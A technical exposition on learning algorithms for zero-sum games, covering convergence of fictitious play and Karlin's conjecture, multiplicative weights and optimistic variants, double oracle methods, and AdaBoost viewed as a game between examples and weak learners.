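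In all the other blocks, each strategy of both players is a best response at some point. Let a be the largest payoff in absolute value. A strategy that is a best response at some point in the block ends the block at most 2aL behind the best score, because its own score and the best score each change by at most aL after that point. Each player's scores therefore lie within 2aL of one another. The expected payoff when both players use their average strategies, multiplied by t, lies within both players' ranges of scores, so the ranges overlap and R is at most 4aL. This bound holds however large R was before the block.

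If we ignore the rounds left over from an incomplete block, R is therefore at most 4aL + εt/2, which is less than εt once t exceeds 8aL/ε.

The same argument gives a convergence rate, because each strategy that the induction removes multiplies the required number of rounds by about 1/ε. A game with m rows and n columns shrinks to a single row and column after m + n − 2 removals, so the gap is O(t^(−1/(m+n−2))), as Shapiro noted in 1958. With ten strategies per player, the exponent is −1/18, so a gap of 0.1 would take 10¹⁸ rounds, ignoring constants.

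### Karlin's conjecture

Fictitious play is usually far faster than this. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap falls as t^(−1/2) in every game. Many methods with regret guarantees have this rate, including multiplicative weights, which Roughgarden presents as a smoothed form of fictitious play. Experiments also supported the conjecture. *Frank-Wolfe Algorithms for Saddle Point Problems* (Gidel, Jebara and Lacoste-Julien, 2016) reports that the observed rate was always at least this good.

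The conjecture concerns only the exponent, and the constant in front may depend on the game. In Zhang and Sandholm's bigger-number game, fictitious play adds every number in turn, as double oracle does. If both players start with 0, the best response to the average of 0, 1, …, M is M + 1, and the gap stays above 2 until the players reach the last of the n numbers. After that it is 2n/t. This exponent is better than the one Karlin conjectured, but with n = 2³⁰ the gap takes about a billion rounds to drop below 2.

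Daskalakis and Pan (2014) disproved the conjecture for the case where ties can be broken arbitrarily at each step, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*. In their game, each player picks a number from 1 to n, and the row player wins 1 if the numbers match. Ties are very common because the row player's best response is any number the column player has used most, and the column player's is any number the row player has used least.

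Their construction puts slow runs of small games inside larger ones. Suppose n = 3, the row player has used all three numbers equally often, and the column player has used 3 the most. The row player then repeats 3 while the column player uses 1 and 2, until the column player's three counts are equal. Both players can then use only 1 and 2 for a while, following a slow run of the two-number game. This stage ends when the row player's counts are equal again, and R has grown by the total regret of the smaller game. Repeating the cycle makes the gap fall only as t^(−1/3), and the same idea gives t^(−1/n) for n numbers.

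This slow run occurs only if ties are broken in the worst way at each step, which no programmer would choose to do. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) proved in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* that if ties are always broken in a fixed order, the gap falls as t^(−1/2) for this game and for every other matrix with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

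Lazarsfeld and colleagues added a second class, in which n strategies form a circle. Each strategy beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and draws with the rest, and the stakes can vary. If both players start from the same mixture, the rate is t^(−1/2) under any common tie-breaking rule. The proof generalises the argument for rock-paper-scissors by showing that the players go round the circle and that the length of each run is at least roughly proportional to the highest score.

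### Games with arbitrarily slow convergence

Wang's 2025 paper showed that Karlin's conjecture can fail even without adversarial tie-breaking, which the earlier results had left open. In its counterexample, each player has ten strategies and the gap falls only as t^(−1/3). Each player uses one of the strategies only in the first round, to create suitable starting scores, and no ties occur after that.

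The other nine strategies form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the players use only one copy at a time. While they use one copy, the payoffs between it and the next copy raise the next copy's scores until the players switch to that next one. By then the scores within the new copy have returned to a pattern with relatively short runs. After about 36k³ rounds, the highest score is about 2k², so the gap is about 1/(9k).

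In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that t^(−1/3) is not the limit. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the gap falls as t^(−1/k):

| k | Strategies per player | Rate | Increase in rounds for a gap ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 100-fold |
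| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 1,000-fold |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 10,000-fold |
| 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 100-million-fold |

In rock-paper-scissors, the highest score rises quickly while runs are short and slowly once they are long. The construction uses this, because the highest score would keep rising quickly if the short runs could be brought back without lowering it. Best responses depend only on the differences between scores, so restoring the differences from an earlier point in play is enough to bring back the short runs.

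A phase is a run of each of the three strategies. In Abernethy and colleagues' version, phase q lasts 9q + 18 rounds and raises the highest score by 1. The game for k = 3 first goes through a bundle of phases, q to 2q − 1, which takes on the order of q² rounds and raises the highest score by q. Play then moves to added strategies for a similar number of rounds, which restores the score differences that belong to the start of phase q + 1. The next bundle covers phases q + 1 to 2q + 1. After q bundles, the number of rounds is of order q³ and the highest score is of order q², so the gap is of order 1/q, or t^(−1/3). In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the highest score would be only about q^1.5 after q³ rounds.

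The difficulty is that the payoffs are fixed in advance, yet they must make the added strategies best responses at exactly the right times. For k = 3 there are seven of these strategies:

- One detects the end of a bundle. Its score stays below the highest until the last phase is complete and then overtakes it. The players use this strategy once, which brings the first reset strategy to the top.
- Three reset strategies lower the scores of Rock, Paper and Scissors, which keeps those strategies out of use during the reset.
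- Three more raise the scores again to the values that the next bundle needs.

In a symmetric game, the payoff of one strategy against another determines the reverse payoff. The payoffs that restore the old scores during a reset must therefore also keep the reset strategies out of use during a bundle. Abernethy and colleagues write the scores and run lengths as polynomials in q, so a finite set of equations for the payoffs covers infinitely many bundles. The enlarged game has its own phases, so applying the same step again gives k = 4, and so on.

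They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The theorem implies that no single exponent works for all games, even without ties. However, it covers only play that begins with one designated strategy, in games with carefully tuned payoffs. Daskalakis and Pan's simulations on random games suggested a rate of t^(−1/2), and nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture for such games.

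Two other questions are open. One is how slowly fictitious play can converge with a given number of strategies and a fixed tie-breaking rule. With 20 strategies per player, the new construction has an exponent of 1/4, while Robinson's proof guarantees only 1/38. The other is which properties of a game ensure Karlin's rate outside the two classes where it is already known to hold.

### Continuous time

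All of this slowness comes from playing in separate rounds. In the continuous-time version, each average moves smoothly towards the current best response, at a speed proportional to 1/t. In both versions, R can change only when a best response changes. In continuous time, the players switch at the exact moment of the tie, which adds nothing to R, so the gap is a constant divided by t. In separate rounds, they usually switch slightly too late, and each late switch can add to R. These additions total about √t in rock-paper-scissors and about t^(1−1/k) in the games of Abernethy and colleagues.

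Christopher Harris proved the 1/t rate for continuous time in 1998. According to Markakis and Santorinaios in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), he also claimed that play in separate rounds would converge equally fast, but it does not. *Pure Exploration via Frank-Wolfe Self-Play* (2025) places Harris's work among the Lyapunov methods, which prove convergence by finding a quantity that always decreases along the path. The duality gap can serve as that quantity in continuous time, but not in separate rounds, where a late switch of strategy can make it rise.

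### Fictitious play as a Frank-Wolfe method

The Frank-Wolfe method, from 1956, minimises a smooth convex function over a convex set. At each step it replaces the function with a linear approximation, finds the corner of the set where the approximation is smallest, and moves part of the way there. In a matrix game the payoff is already linear in each player's mixture and the corners are the pure strategies, so finding the best corner means finding a best response. Janice Hammond pointed out in 1984 that when both players take such steps with step size 1/(t+1), the result is fictitious play.

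On a smooth convex function, Frank-Wolfe has an error of order 1/t. The proof relies on the inequality

new error ≤ old error − γg + Cγ²,

where γ is the step size, g measures the possible improvement and C depends on the curvature of the function. With small enough steps, the gain γg outweighs the last term.

Gidel and colleagues explain why this fails for games. Let gₓ and g_y be what the row and column players could each gain by switching to a best response. When both take a step of size γ, the payoff xᵀMy changes by γ(gₓ − g_y), plus a term of order γ². The proof needs the sum of the two gains, which is the duality gap, but only their difference appears. In rock-paper-scissors the two gains are equal, so the payoff is 0 in every round and does not measure progress. The smooth theory does not apply to the duality gap, which would be a better target, because the gap has kinks wherever best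 responses tie.

Gidel and colleagues prove fast convergence when the payoff has enough curvature in each player's own choice, relative to how strongly the players interact. A matrix game has no such curvature, and the only general rate they can give for it is the one from Robinson's proof, with the number of corners replacing the number of strategies.

That guarantee is nearly meaningless for games with combinatorial strategies, though the method can still work well on them. In one experiment by Gidel and colleagues, two universities compete for students by assigning them to shared rooms. A pure strategy pairs up all the students, and 256 students can be paired in more than 10²⁵⁰ ways. A standard matching algorithm finds a best response in time proportional to the cube of the number of students. With the step size 2/(t+2), nearly twice that of fictitious play for large t, the gap shrank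 roughly as 1/t². Gidel and colleagues suggest that such fast rates arise when the equilibrium is a pair of pure strategies, which is likely with random payoffs.

### Choosing the step greedily

The Frank-Wolfe view suggests choosing a new step size in each round instead of using 1/(t+1), but Hammond had already found matrix games in which one such rule diverges. Markakis and Santorinaios study a greedy rule that picks the step size that gives the smallest duality gap.

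Rock-paper-scissors again shows the problem. Both players start with Rock, and the best response is Paper. After a step of size η, the mixture is Rock with probability 1 − η and Paper with probability η. Paper earns 1 − η against it and Scissors earns 2η − 1. The gap reaches its minimum of 2/3 at η = 2/3, where Paper and Scissors tie at 1/3 each. If the tie goes to Paper, any further step towards Paper raises what Scissors can earn, and so raises the gap. The best step is therefore 0, and it remains 0 in every later round because nothing changes. Markakis and Santorinaios found that their program escaped only because rounding errors made some steps about four billionths too long, which was enough to break the tie in favour of Scissors.

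Their "almost greedy" version causes this accident deliberately by requiring every step to be at least some small δ. At the tie, the players take a step of size δ towards Paper. The gap rises very slightly, but Scissors is now the only best response, so the next step can reduce the gap. If the best responses are still best after a step of size η, the gap is multiplied by exactly 1 − η.

To bound how fast the gap shrinks, Markakis and Santorinaios compare it with the margin by which the best responses beat the other strategies. If the margin is at least κ times the gap, the greedy step is at least κ/2 times the gap, and two rounds together reduce the gap by at least κ/4 times its square. The gap then falls in proportion to 1/(κT) over T rounds. With a fixed δ, it stops falling at about √(δ/κ), though δ can also shrink during the run.

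The weak point is κ, which depends on the game and which they could not bound. They define it as the largest ratio of margin to gap over all pairs of mixtures outside equilibrium, but the proof needs a lower bound on that ratio. Close to a tie, the margin can be tiny even when the gap is large. The theorem is therefore best read as a conditional result that the gap falls as 1/T in runs where the ratio stays above a positive constant.

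In experiments on random games with n = 50 and n = 500 strategies per player, the method's gap was close to n/T. To reach a gap of 10⁻⁴ in a game with 50 strategies, ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds and the almost greedy version took just over 4.

This comparison used payoff matrices that fit in memory. The greedy rule finds its step by binary search, with up to about 50 trials, and each trial needs information about the duality gap at a new pair of mixtures. If the players had only best-response oracles, each trial would need a new best response for each player, and a slow oracle could use up most of the time the rule saves.

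## Reweighting strategies after every round: multiplicative weights

In fictitious play, a player always plays the strategy with the best record, so a tiny change in the records can make the player switch to a different strategy. Multiplicative weights, or Hedge, instead spreads probability over all the strategies, giving more to those with better records.

Suppose the row player has n strategies, few enough to list, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Let ℓₜ(i) = 1 − (Myₜ)ᵢ be the loss of strategy i in round t, the amount by which its payoff falls short of 1. Every strategy starts with weight w₁(i) = 1. In each round, the player does two things:

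1. Play strategy i with probability xₜ(i) = wₜ(i)/Wₜ, where Wₜ is the sum of all the weights.
2. Observe the loss that each strategy has against yₜ, and set wₜ₊₁(i) = wₜ(i) · exp(−ηℓₜ(i)).

The learning rate η > 0 determines how strongly one round changes the weights. Freund and Schapire write the factor e^(−ηℓ) as β^ℓ, where β = e^(−η) is between 0 and 1. If β = 1/2, a loss of 1 halves a strategy's weight and a loss of 0 leaves it unchanged.

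In the earlier example, the opponent plays Rock ten times in a row. If a draw counts as a loss of 1/2, the losses in each round are 1/2 for Rock, 0 for Paper and 1 for Scissors. After ten rounds with β = 1/2, the weights of Rock, Paper and Scissors are 1/32, 1 and 1/1024, so the player chooses Paper with probability 97%. On the ±1 scale, the uniform mixture had a regret of 10, while multiplicative weights has a regret of about 3.6, most of it from the first four rounds.

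### The regret bound

The proof tracks the total weight W. After T rounds, W is at least the weight of the best single strategy, exp(−ηL*), where L* is that strategy's total loss.

W also cannot stay large if the player keeps losing. In one round it changes by the factor ∑ᵢ xₜ(i) exp(−ηℓₜ(i)). If every strategy had the same loss, this factor would be exp(−η × the player's expected loss). Differences between the losses make it slightly larger, but by no more than a factor of exp(η²/8), according to Hoeffding's lemma for quantities between 0 and 1. Since W starts at n, a player with total expected loss L ends with

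ln W ≤ ln n − ηL + η²T/8.

Combining this with ln W ≥ −ηL* and dividing by η gives

regret = L − L* ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8.

The first term grows as η shrinks, because the player is slower to find the good strategies, and the second grows with η, because the player overreacts to single rounds. Setting η = √(8 ln n/T) minimizes their sum and keeps the regret to at most √(T ln n/2). The average regret per round is then at most √(ln n/(2T)), which tends to zero as T grows.

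The proof holds for any opponent, even one who knows the rule and sees each mixture before replying. Such an opponent can beat fictitious play in every round. Setting η to the compromise value requires knowing T in advance, but Dinh, McAleer and colleagues (2022) note in *Online Double Oracle* that standard fixes for an unknown T raise the bound only by a constant factor.

### From low regret to an equilibrium

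Now let the column player have any finite number of strategies and a best-response oracle. In each round the row player uses multiplicative weights, and the column player's yₜ is a best response to xₜ. Write x̄ and ȳ for the averages over T rounds and R for the row player's regret. Freund and Schapire's central result follows from one line:

min_j (x̄ᵀM)ⱼ ≥ (1/T) ∑ₜ min_j (xₜᵀM)ⱼ = (1/T) ∑ₜ xₜᵀMyₜ = max_i (Mȳ)ᵢ − R/T.

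The inequality holds because a column player who can choose a new column in every round does at least as well as one who must choose a single column for all of them. The middle step uses the fact that yₜ is a best response, and the last step is the definition of regret. Rearranged, the line bounds the duality gap:

gap(x̄, ȳ) = max_i (Mȳ)ᵢ − min_j (x̄ᵀM)ⱼ ≤ R/T.

The minimax theorem follows almost at once. The guarantee of x̄ cannot exceed the best guarantee available to the row player, and the column player's best guarantee is at least as good as that of ȳ. Therefore

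max_x min_y xᵀMy ≥ min_y max_x xᵀMy − √(ln n/(2T)).

T appears only in the error term, which we can make as small as we like by increasing T, so the left side is at least min_y max_x xᵀMy. It cannot be larger, because a player who knows the opponent's mixture before replying does at least as well as one who doesn't, so the two sides are equal. The proof also gives a way to compute the mixtures.

For 1,000 strategies and a gap of at most 0.05, about 1,380 rounds (ln(1000)/(2 × 0.05²)) with η = 0.2 are enough. Freund and Schapire's original bound has larger constants and gives about 5,800. A million strategies would only double the number of rounds, but a gap of 0.01 would multiply it by 25.

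The bound does not depend on the number of columns. Even if the column player has 10¹⁸ strategies, ȳ uses at most about 1,380 of them, though fewer may be enough. In boosting, the rows are training examples and the oracle is a weak learner, which gives a version of AdaBoost.

If the oracle is imperfect but every reply is within δ of the best, the bound on the gap rises by only δ. One more call to an exact oracle, against x̄, is enough to compute the actual gap, so the players can stop early if it is already small enough.

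In the worst case, multiplicative weights needs far fewer rounds than double oracle, but every round involves all n weights. In the bigger-number game with n = 2³⁰, double oracle may take about a billion rounds. Multiplicative weights reduces the gap to 0.05 in about 66,500 rounds, allowing for payoffs between −2 and 2, but updates about a billion weights in each round.

### Why the averages converge when play does not

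Both players can also use multiplicative weights. Their average strategies then converge to equilibrium because both players have low regret, but the mixtures they play in each round may move away from it.

In matching pennies, with a payoff of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, both players choose heads half the time at equilibrium. Let a and b be the logarithms of the row and column players' odds of choosing heads, so a = b = 0 at equilibrium. Near that point, one round changes a by about ηb/2 and b by about −ηa/2. This change is perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium to (a, b), so the players circle the equilibrium, and each step takes them slightly further from it. With η = 0.2, a circuit takes about 63 rounds, and the distance from equilibrium doubles in about 140 rounds.

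Over a circuit, each player favours heads about as often as tails, so the average probability of heads stays close to one half. The regret bound requires roughly this balance, because a fixed strategy that does well in one part of the circuit does badly in the rest.

James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that the outward drift leads to the boundary, where some strategies have almost no probability, even if the equilibrium uses every strategy. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) extends this result to almost all zero-sum games, although an assumption in its theorem excludes rock-paper-scissors. The drift matters for predicting what learning players will do at a given time, but it is harmless for computing a solution, because averaging each player's probabilities over the rounds is easy.

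### Optimistic updates

An optimistic player uses the latest round as a forecast of the next one. The rule is ordinary multiplicative weights, except that the most recent loss counts twice:

xₜ(i) ∝ exp(−η(ℓ₁(i) + … + ℓₜ₋₁(i) + ℓₜ₋₁(i))).

Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, bound the regret of this rule by

(ln n)/η + η ∑ₜ ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖² − (1/4η) ∑ₜ ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖²,

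where uₜ = Myₜ contains the payoffs of the player's strategies. The norm of uₜ − uₜ₋₁ is the largest change in any of these payoffs, and the norm of xₜ − xₜ₋₁ is the total change in the player's probabilities. The bound therefore grows when the forecasts are bad and shrinks when the player's own mixture moves.

In a fixed game, a player's payoffs change only when the opponent's mixture changes, and by no more than the mixture does. If both players are optimistic and η is at most 1/2, the negative term in each player's regret bound offsets the forecast errors in the other's. With n strategies each and η = 1/2, the two regrets add up to at most 4 ln n regardless of the number of rounds, so the gap falls as 1/T instead of 1/√T.

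*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives this bound explicitly. With 1,000 strategies per player, reaching a gap of 0.05 takes about 550 rounds, compared with about 5,500 when both players use the ordinary rule. For a gap of 0.005, the numbers are 5,500 and 550,000.

The speedup depends on both players changing their strategies gradually. A best-responding opponent can jump from one pure strategy to another in every round, which makes the last payoff a poor forecast of the next one. The 1/T guarantee therefore does not apply when one player has too many strategies to list and relies on an oracle.

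Most of the recent progress concerns games with more players or without the zero-sum property. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) proves that each of N players with at most d strategies can keep their regret below 96√N(2 + ln d), however many rounds they play. For two players with 1,000 strategies each, this bound is about 1,200 per player. In a zero-sum game, the older bound of 4 ln n is much lower, at about 28 for both players together.

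Optimism also stops the outward drift. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, proved with the help of ChatGPT that the mixtures themselves converge to an equilibrium if η is small enough. Earlier proofs for matrix games assumed a unique equilibrium.

However, convergence can be extremely slow. For any number of rounds, there is a game with two strategies per player in which the mixtures are still far from equilibrium after that many rounds. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, trace this to equilibria that use some strategy with a very small probability δ. Play then spends long periods near the boundary, where each round makes hardly any progress, and the time needed to converge grows exponentially in 1/δ.

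Playing the averages is a simple way around the problem. In Cai and colleagues' method, each player runs the optimistic rule privately and plays the running average of the mixtures it produces. The rule needs the payoffs against the opponent's latest private mixture, but the player sees only the payoffs against the opponent's average. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's mixture, multiplying the payoffs observed in round t by t gives the sum of the payoffs against all the opponent's private mixtures so far. Subtracting the sum for the earlier rounds leaves the payoffs the rule needs. The mixtures that the players actually use then have the 1/T rate.

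### Online double oracle: restarting when the list grows

Multiplicative weights assumes a fixed list of strategies. Online double oracle, the algorithm of Dinh and colleagues, starts with one strategy per player and extends the lists during play. Each player runs multiplicative weights on their own list. After every round, they search the full game for a best response to the opponent's average play since the last addition. If that response isn't already on their list, they add it and reset all weights to equal values.

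Each addition to the list starts a new window of play. If the window with i strategies lasts Tᵢ rounds, the regret against the list in that window is at most √(Tᵢ ln(i)/2). A strategy outside the list can have done better than the best listed one only because of the window's last round, since otherwise the search would have found it and ended the window earlier. If the final list has k strategies, there are k windows, and their regrets over all T rounds sum to at most √(Tk ln(k)/2), so the average regret per round is at most √(k ln k/(2T)).

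This bound does not depend on n, the size of the full game, but it is smaller than √(ln n/(2T)) only if n is larger than kᵏ, which is 10 billion for k = 10 and about 10⁴⁴ for k = 30. For an ordinary game with a few thousand strategies, the guarantee is usually worse than that of plain multiplicative weights. The method's advantage is that each player stores k weights instead of n, which makes it usable when n is extremely large. But k can be as large as n, as Dinh and colleagues show with a game much like the bigger-number game.

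Their experimental results are more encouraging than the bound. On random matrices with a fixed number of columns, k soon levelled off as they added rows. In 15 games taken from practice, the method converged faster than fictitious play, multiplicative weights and double oracle in almost every case. However, the comparison with double oracle counted every step of an iterative solver for the restricted games, although a linear program would have solved those games directly.

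### Virtual double oracle: reconstructing a newcomer's weight

Resetting the weights discards what the player has learned about the older strategies. Dinh and colleagues justify this by assuming an arbitrary opponent, whose past play doesn't predict its future play. But a program that solves a game controls both players and can keep a record of their mixtures. Virtual double oracle uses this record to give each new strategy the weight it would have had, had it been on the list from the start.

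This does not require replaying the past. By linearity, the total payoff of strategy s over τ rounds is

∑ₜ (Myₜ)ₛ = τ(Mȳ)ₛ,

where ȳ is the opponent's average mixture over those rounds. One evaluation against ȳ therefore gives the newcomer's whole record, and its weight is exp(ητ(Mȳ)ₛ). The older strategies keep the weights they have on the same scale.

*Virtual Double Oracle* gives an example in which two old strategies have weights 2 and 1, and a new strategy is added with weight 3. The player now uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so the first old strategy is still twice as likely as the second. Online double oracle would reset all three probabilities to 1/3.

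The regret proof changes only because the total weight W now increases whenever we add a strategy. Each increase contributes a term ln(new W / old W) to the bound. In the example, W goes from 3 to 6, so the term is ln 2, or 0.69. For a new strategy that receives 99% of the probability, the term is 4.6. If C is the sum of these terms plus the logarithm of the initial list's size, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the regret is at most C/η + ηT/2.

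If C is at most ck for both players, where c is a constant, the right choice of η gives a gap of at most 2√(2ck/T). This is the √(k/T) rate. Ignoring c, it improves on online double oracle by a factor of √(ln k), which is about 2.2 for 130 strategies.

The condition on C can fail. A new strategy is the best response to the opponent's whole history, so it starts with at least as much weight as any strategy on the list, and its lead in average payoff is multiplied by ητ in the exponent of its weight. Suppose η = 1/11 and, after 1,000 rounds, the new strategy's average payoff is 0.1 higher than that of the best old strategy. It then enters with about 8,900 times that strategy's weight, which is almost all the weight if the list is short. Such an addition could carry a penalty of about 9.

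Over as many as 65,536 rounds in two poker games, the ratio of C to the number of listed strategies never exceeded 1.03. On random matrices, the highest ratio rose from 2.8 with 25 strategies per player to 4.0 with 250. These figures make the condition plausible, but they come from runs with η fixed at 1/11. The theorem requires the condition to hold at the bound's prescribed η, which depends on T and k.

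A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only the strategies found so far. The gap in the full game is the gap within the final lists plus whatever the players could still gain from strategies outside them. An exact best-response search at the end of a run can measure this extra gain, but the theorem does not bound it. Online double oracle's bound covers all the strategies in the game, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

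### Experiments with reconstructed weights

A long history can concentrate nearly all the probability on one strategy, so *Virtual Double Oracle* also tests a discounted version that divides the exponent ητ(Mȳ)ₛ by a number β whenever it reconstructs the weights. Setting β = 1 gives the original method, and β = ∞ restarts with equal weights. As β approaches 0, the player moves all the probability to the strategy with the best record, much as in fictitious play.

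The following results are for exact oracles after 200 best-response searches per player. They show half the duality gap divided by the game's largest payoff:

| Game | Equal-weight restart | Full history (β = 1) | Best discount | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 0.0019 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | about 0 |
| Leduc poker | 0.0142 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 | 0.0048 |
| Leduc poker, eight cards | 0.0139 | 0.0078 | 0.0082 | 0.0050 |
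| Goofspiel (four-card bidding game) | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Blotto (10 coins, three fields) | 0.026 | 0.092 | 0.009 | about 0 |
| Liar's dice (five-sided dice) | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 | 0.104 |

The three variants of multiplicative weights differ only in how they set the weights after adding a strategy, so comparing them isolates the effect of that choice. Using the full history helps in five of the six games but makes the gap more than three times as large in Blotto. The discounted variant's results look somewhat better than they should, because the experimenters chose β for each game after seeing the outcomes.

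Ordinary double oracle has the smallest gap in every game. Solving the restricted games exactly takes little compute when the lists are short and the payoffs are known. The case for reweighting is therefore strongest where exact solutions are impractical, as with policies trained by reinforcement learning. But best responses are also less reliable there, and keeping the full history hurts. When the oracle replaced 10% of its actions with random ones, the gap in Leduc poker was 0.031 with the full history and 0.022 with equal-weight restarts. A heavy discount, β = 50, reduced it to 0.017.

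## Boosting as a zero-sum game between examples and weak learners

Boosting combines multiplicative weights on training examples with an oracle called a weak learner, which returns a classifier slightly better than guessing on any weighting of the examples. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked in 1988 whether a weak learner could always be turned into a learner with arbitrarily high accuracy, and Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can. In 1996 Freund and Schapire derived much of the answer from the minimax theorem.

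### The game and its value

The game uses n examples x₁, …, xₙ with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1. The example player picks an example i and the classifier player picks a classifier h. The classifier player receives 1 if h(xᵢ) = yᵢ and 0 otherwise. A mixed strategy for the example player is a weighting D of the examples, and the payoff of h against D is the weighted accuracy of h under D.

The weak-learning assumption is that for some g > 0, every weighting leaves at least one classifier with accuracy 1/2 + g or more. This is a statement about the value of the game:

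v = min_D max_h ∑ᵢ D(i) · 1[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ] ≥ 1/2 + g.

By the minimax theorem, the classifier player has a mixture w that, for every example, puts a total probability of at least 1/2 + g on the classifiers that label it correctly. That is more than half, so a vote weighted by w labels all n examples correctly.

Here is a small case with three examples and three classifiers, each wrong on one example:

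| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under any weighting, some example has weight at most 1/3, and the classifier that is wrong only on that example has accuracy of at least 2/3. So g = 1/6, and a majority vote of A, B and C is right on every example.

The assumption is stronger than it sounds, because it must hold even for the worst weighting of the examples. In the lecture *Game Theory and Boosting*, Warmuth (2009) classifies eleven apples as natural or artificial using four decision stumps, rules that compare one feature with a threshold. Three of the stumps are right on nine apples each, but each of the four gets exactly one apple right in a particular pair. If each apple in that pair has half the weight, every stump has accuracy 1/2, so the assumption fails. No weighted vote of the four stumps can get both apples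 right.

### AdaBoost step by step

The theorem guarantees that a good vote exists but does not find it. AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire (1995) introduced in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, does. It starts with equal weights D₁(i) = 1/n and repeats three steps:

1. Call the weak learner on the weighting Dₜ. It returns a classifier hₜ, whose weighted error is εₜ.
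2. Give hₜ a voting weight of αₜ = ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ). An error of 0.4 earns 0.20 and an error of 0.1 earns 1.10.
3. Multiply the weight of every example that hₜ got right by exp(−αₜ), and of every example it got wrong by exp(αₜ). Divide all the weights by their sum Zₜ to get Dₜ₊₁.

After T rounds the output is the sign of F(x) = ∑ₜ αₜhₜ(x). The update is multiplicative weights with a learning rate that depends on how good the latest classifier was.

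After the update, hₜ has accuracy exactly 1/2. Before the division by Zₜ, the examples it got wrong have total weight εₜ exp(αₜ) = √(εₜ(1 − εₜ)), and those it got right have the same total. The weak learner therefore has to return a different hypothesis in the next round.

In the three-example game, AdaBoost proceeds as follows if the weak learner always returns the best classifier and breaks ties alphabetically:

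| Round | Weights of examples 1, 2, 3 | Classifier | Error | Voting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | A | 1/3 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | B | 1/4 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | C | 1/6 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1/5, 3/10, 1/2 | A | 1/5 | 0.69 |

After two rounds, B outvotes A, so the vote is wrong on example 2. After three rounds, no classifier can outvote the other two, and the vote is right on every example.

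### The training-error bound

To bound the number of mistakes, we follow one example's weight through all T rounds. It starts at 1/n, and each round multiplies it by exp(−αₜyᵢhₜ(xᵢ))/Zₜ, so

D_{T+1}(i) = exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) / (n · Z₁Z₂⋯Z_T).

The final weights sum to 1, which gives

(1/n) ∑ᵢ exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) = Z₁Z₂⋯Z_T.

If the vote is wrong on example i, then yᵢF(xᵢ) ≤ 0 and that example's term in the sum is at least 1. So the left side is at least the fraction of examples the vote gets wrong.

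Each Zₜ is the sum of the two equal totals above, so Zₜ = 2√(εₜ(1 − εₜ)). (The formula for αₜ is the choice that makes Zₜ as small as possible.) Writing εₜ = 1/2 − gₜ, this becomes √(1 − 4gₜ²), which is at most exp(−2gₜ²). Hence

training error ≤ exp(−2 ∑ₜ gₜ²) ≤ exp(−2g²T).

The training error is a multiple of 1/n, so it must be zero once the bound falls below 1/n. This happens when T exceeds ln(n)/(2g²). For 10,000 examples and g = 0.1, this threshold is 9.21/0.02, or about 460.5, so 461 rounds are enough.

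Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate also needs 461 rounds, since its bound on average regret, √(ln n/(2T)), drops below g at the same point. But choosing that learning rate requires knowing g in advance, whereas AdaBoost measures gₜ in each round, and its bound falls faster when gₜ is larger. If half the classifiers have accuracy 0.6 and half 0.7, AdaBoost's bound becomes exp(−0.05T), and 185 rounds are enough.

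### Example weights that never settle

If the three-example run continues, A, B and C keep taking turns. Each example's weight approaches a cycle of 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19, which averages to the equilibrium weight of 1/3.

Cynthia Rudin, Schapire and Ingrid Daubechies asked in 2012 whether AdaBoost's weights always approach a finite cycle when the weak learner returns the best classifier every time. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, Erik Wang (2026) gives a counterexample with 2,500 examples, eight classifiers and g = 0.1. It combines two small games, and each update goes to one of them. Both games approach the same cycle, but at different rates, and the ratio of the logarithms of those rates is irrational. The share of updates that goes to each game therefore tends to an irrational number, which is impossible if the weights approach a finite cycle.

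GPT-5.4 Pro produced the key arguments, and Claude Opus 4.6 critiqued them. The first version had 10³⁰ examples, and later work with newer models reduced the number to 2,500. The result does not affect the bound on training error, which does not require the weights to converge.

### Margins

The margin of an example is the share of the vote for the right label minus the share for the wrong one:

mᵢ = yᵢ ∑ₜ wₜhₜ(xᵢ), where wₜ = αₜ/(α₁ + … + α_T).

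An example's margin is positive when the vote is right and equals 1 when every classifier is right. A classifier's edge is the corresponding quantity for weighted examples, its weighted accuracy minus its weighted error.

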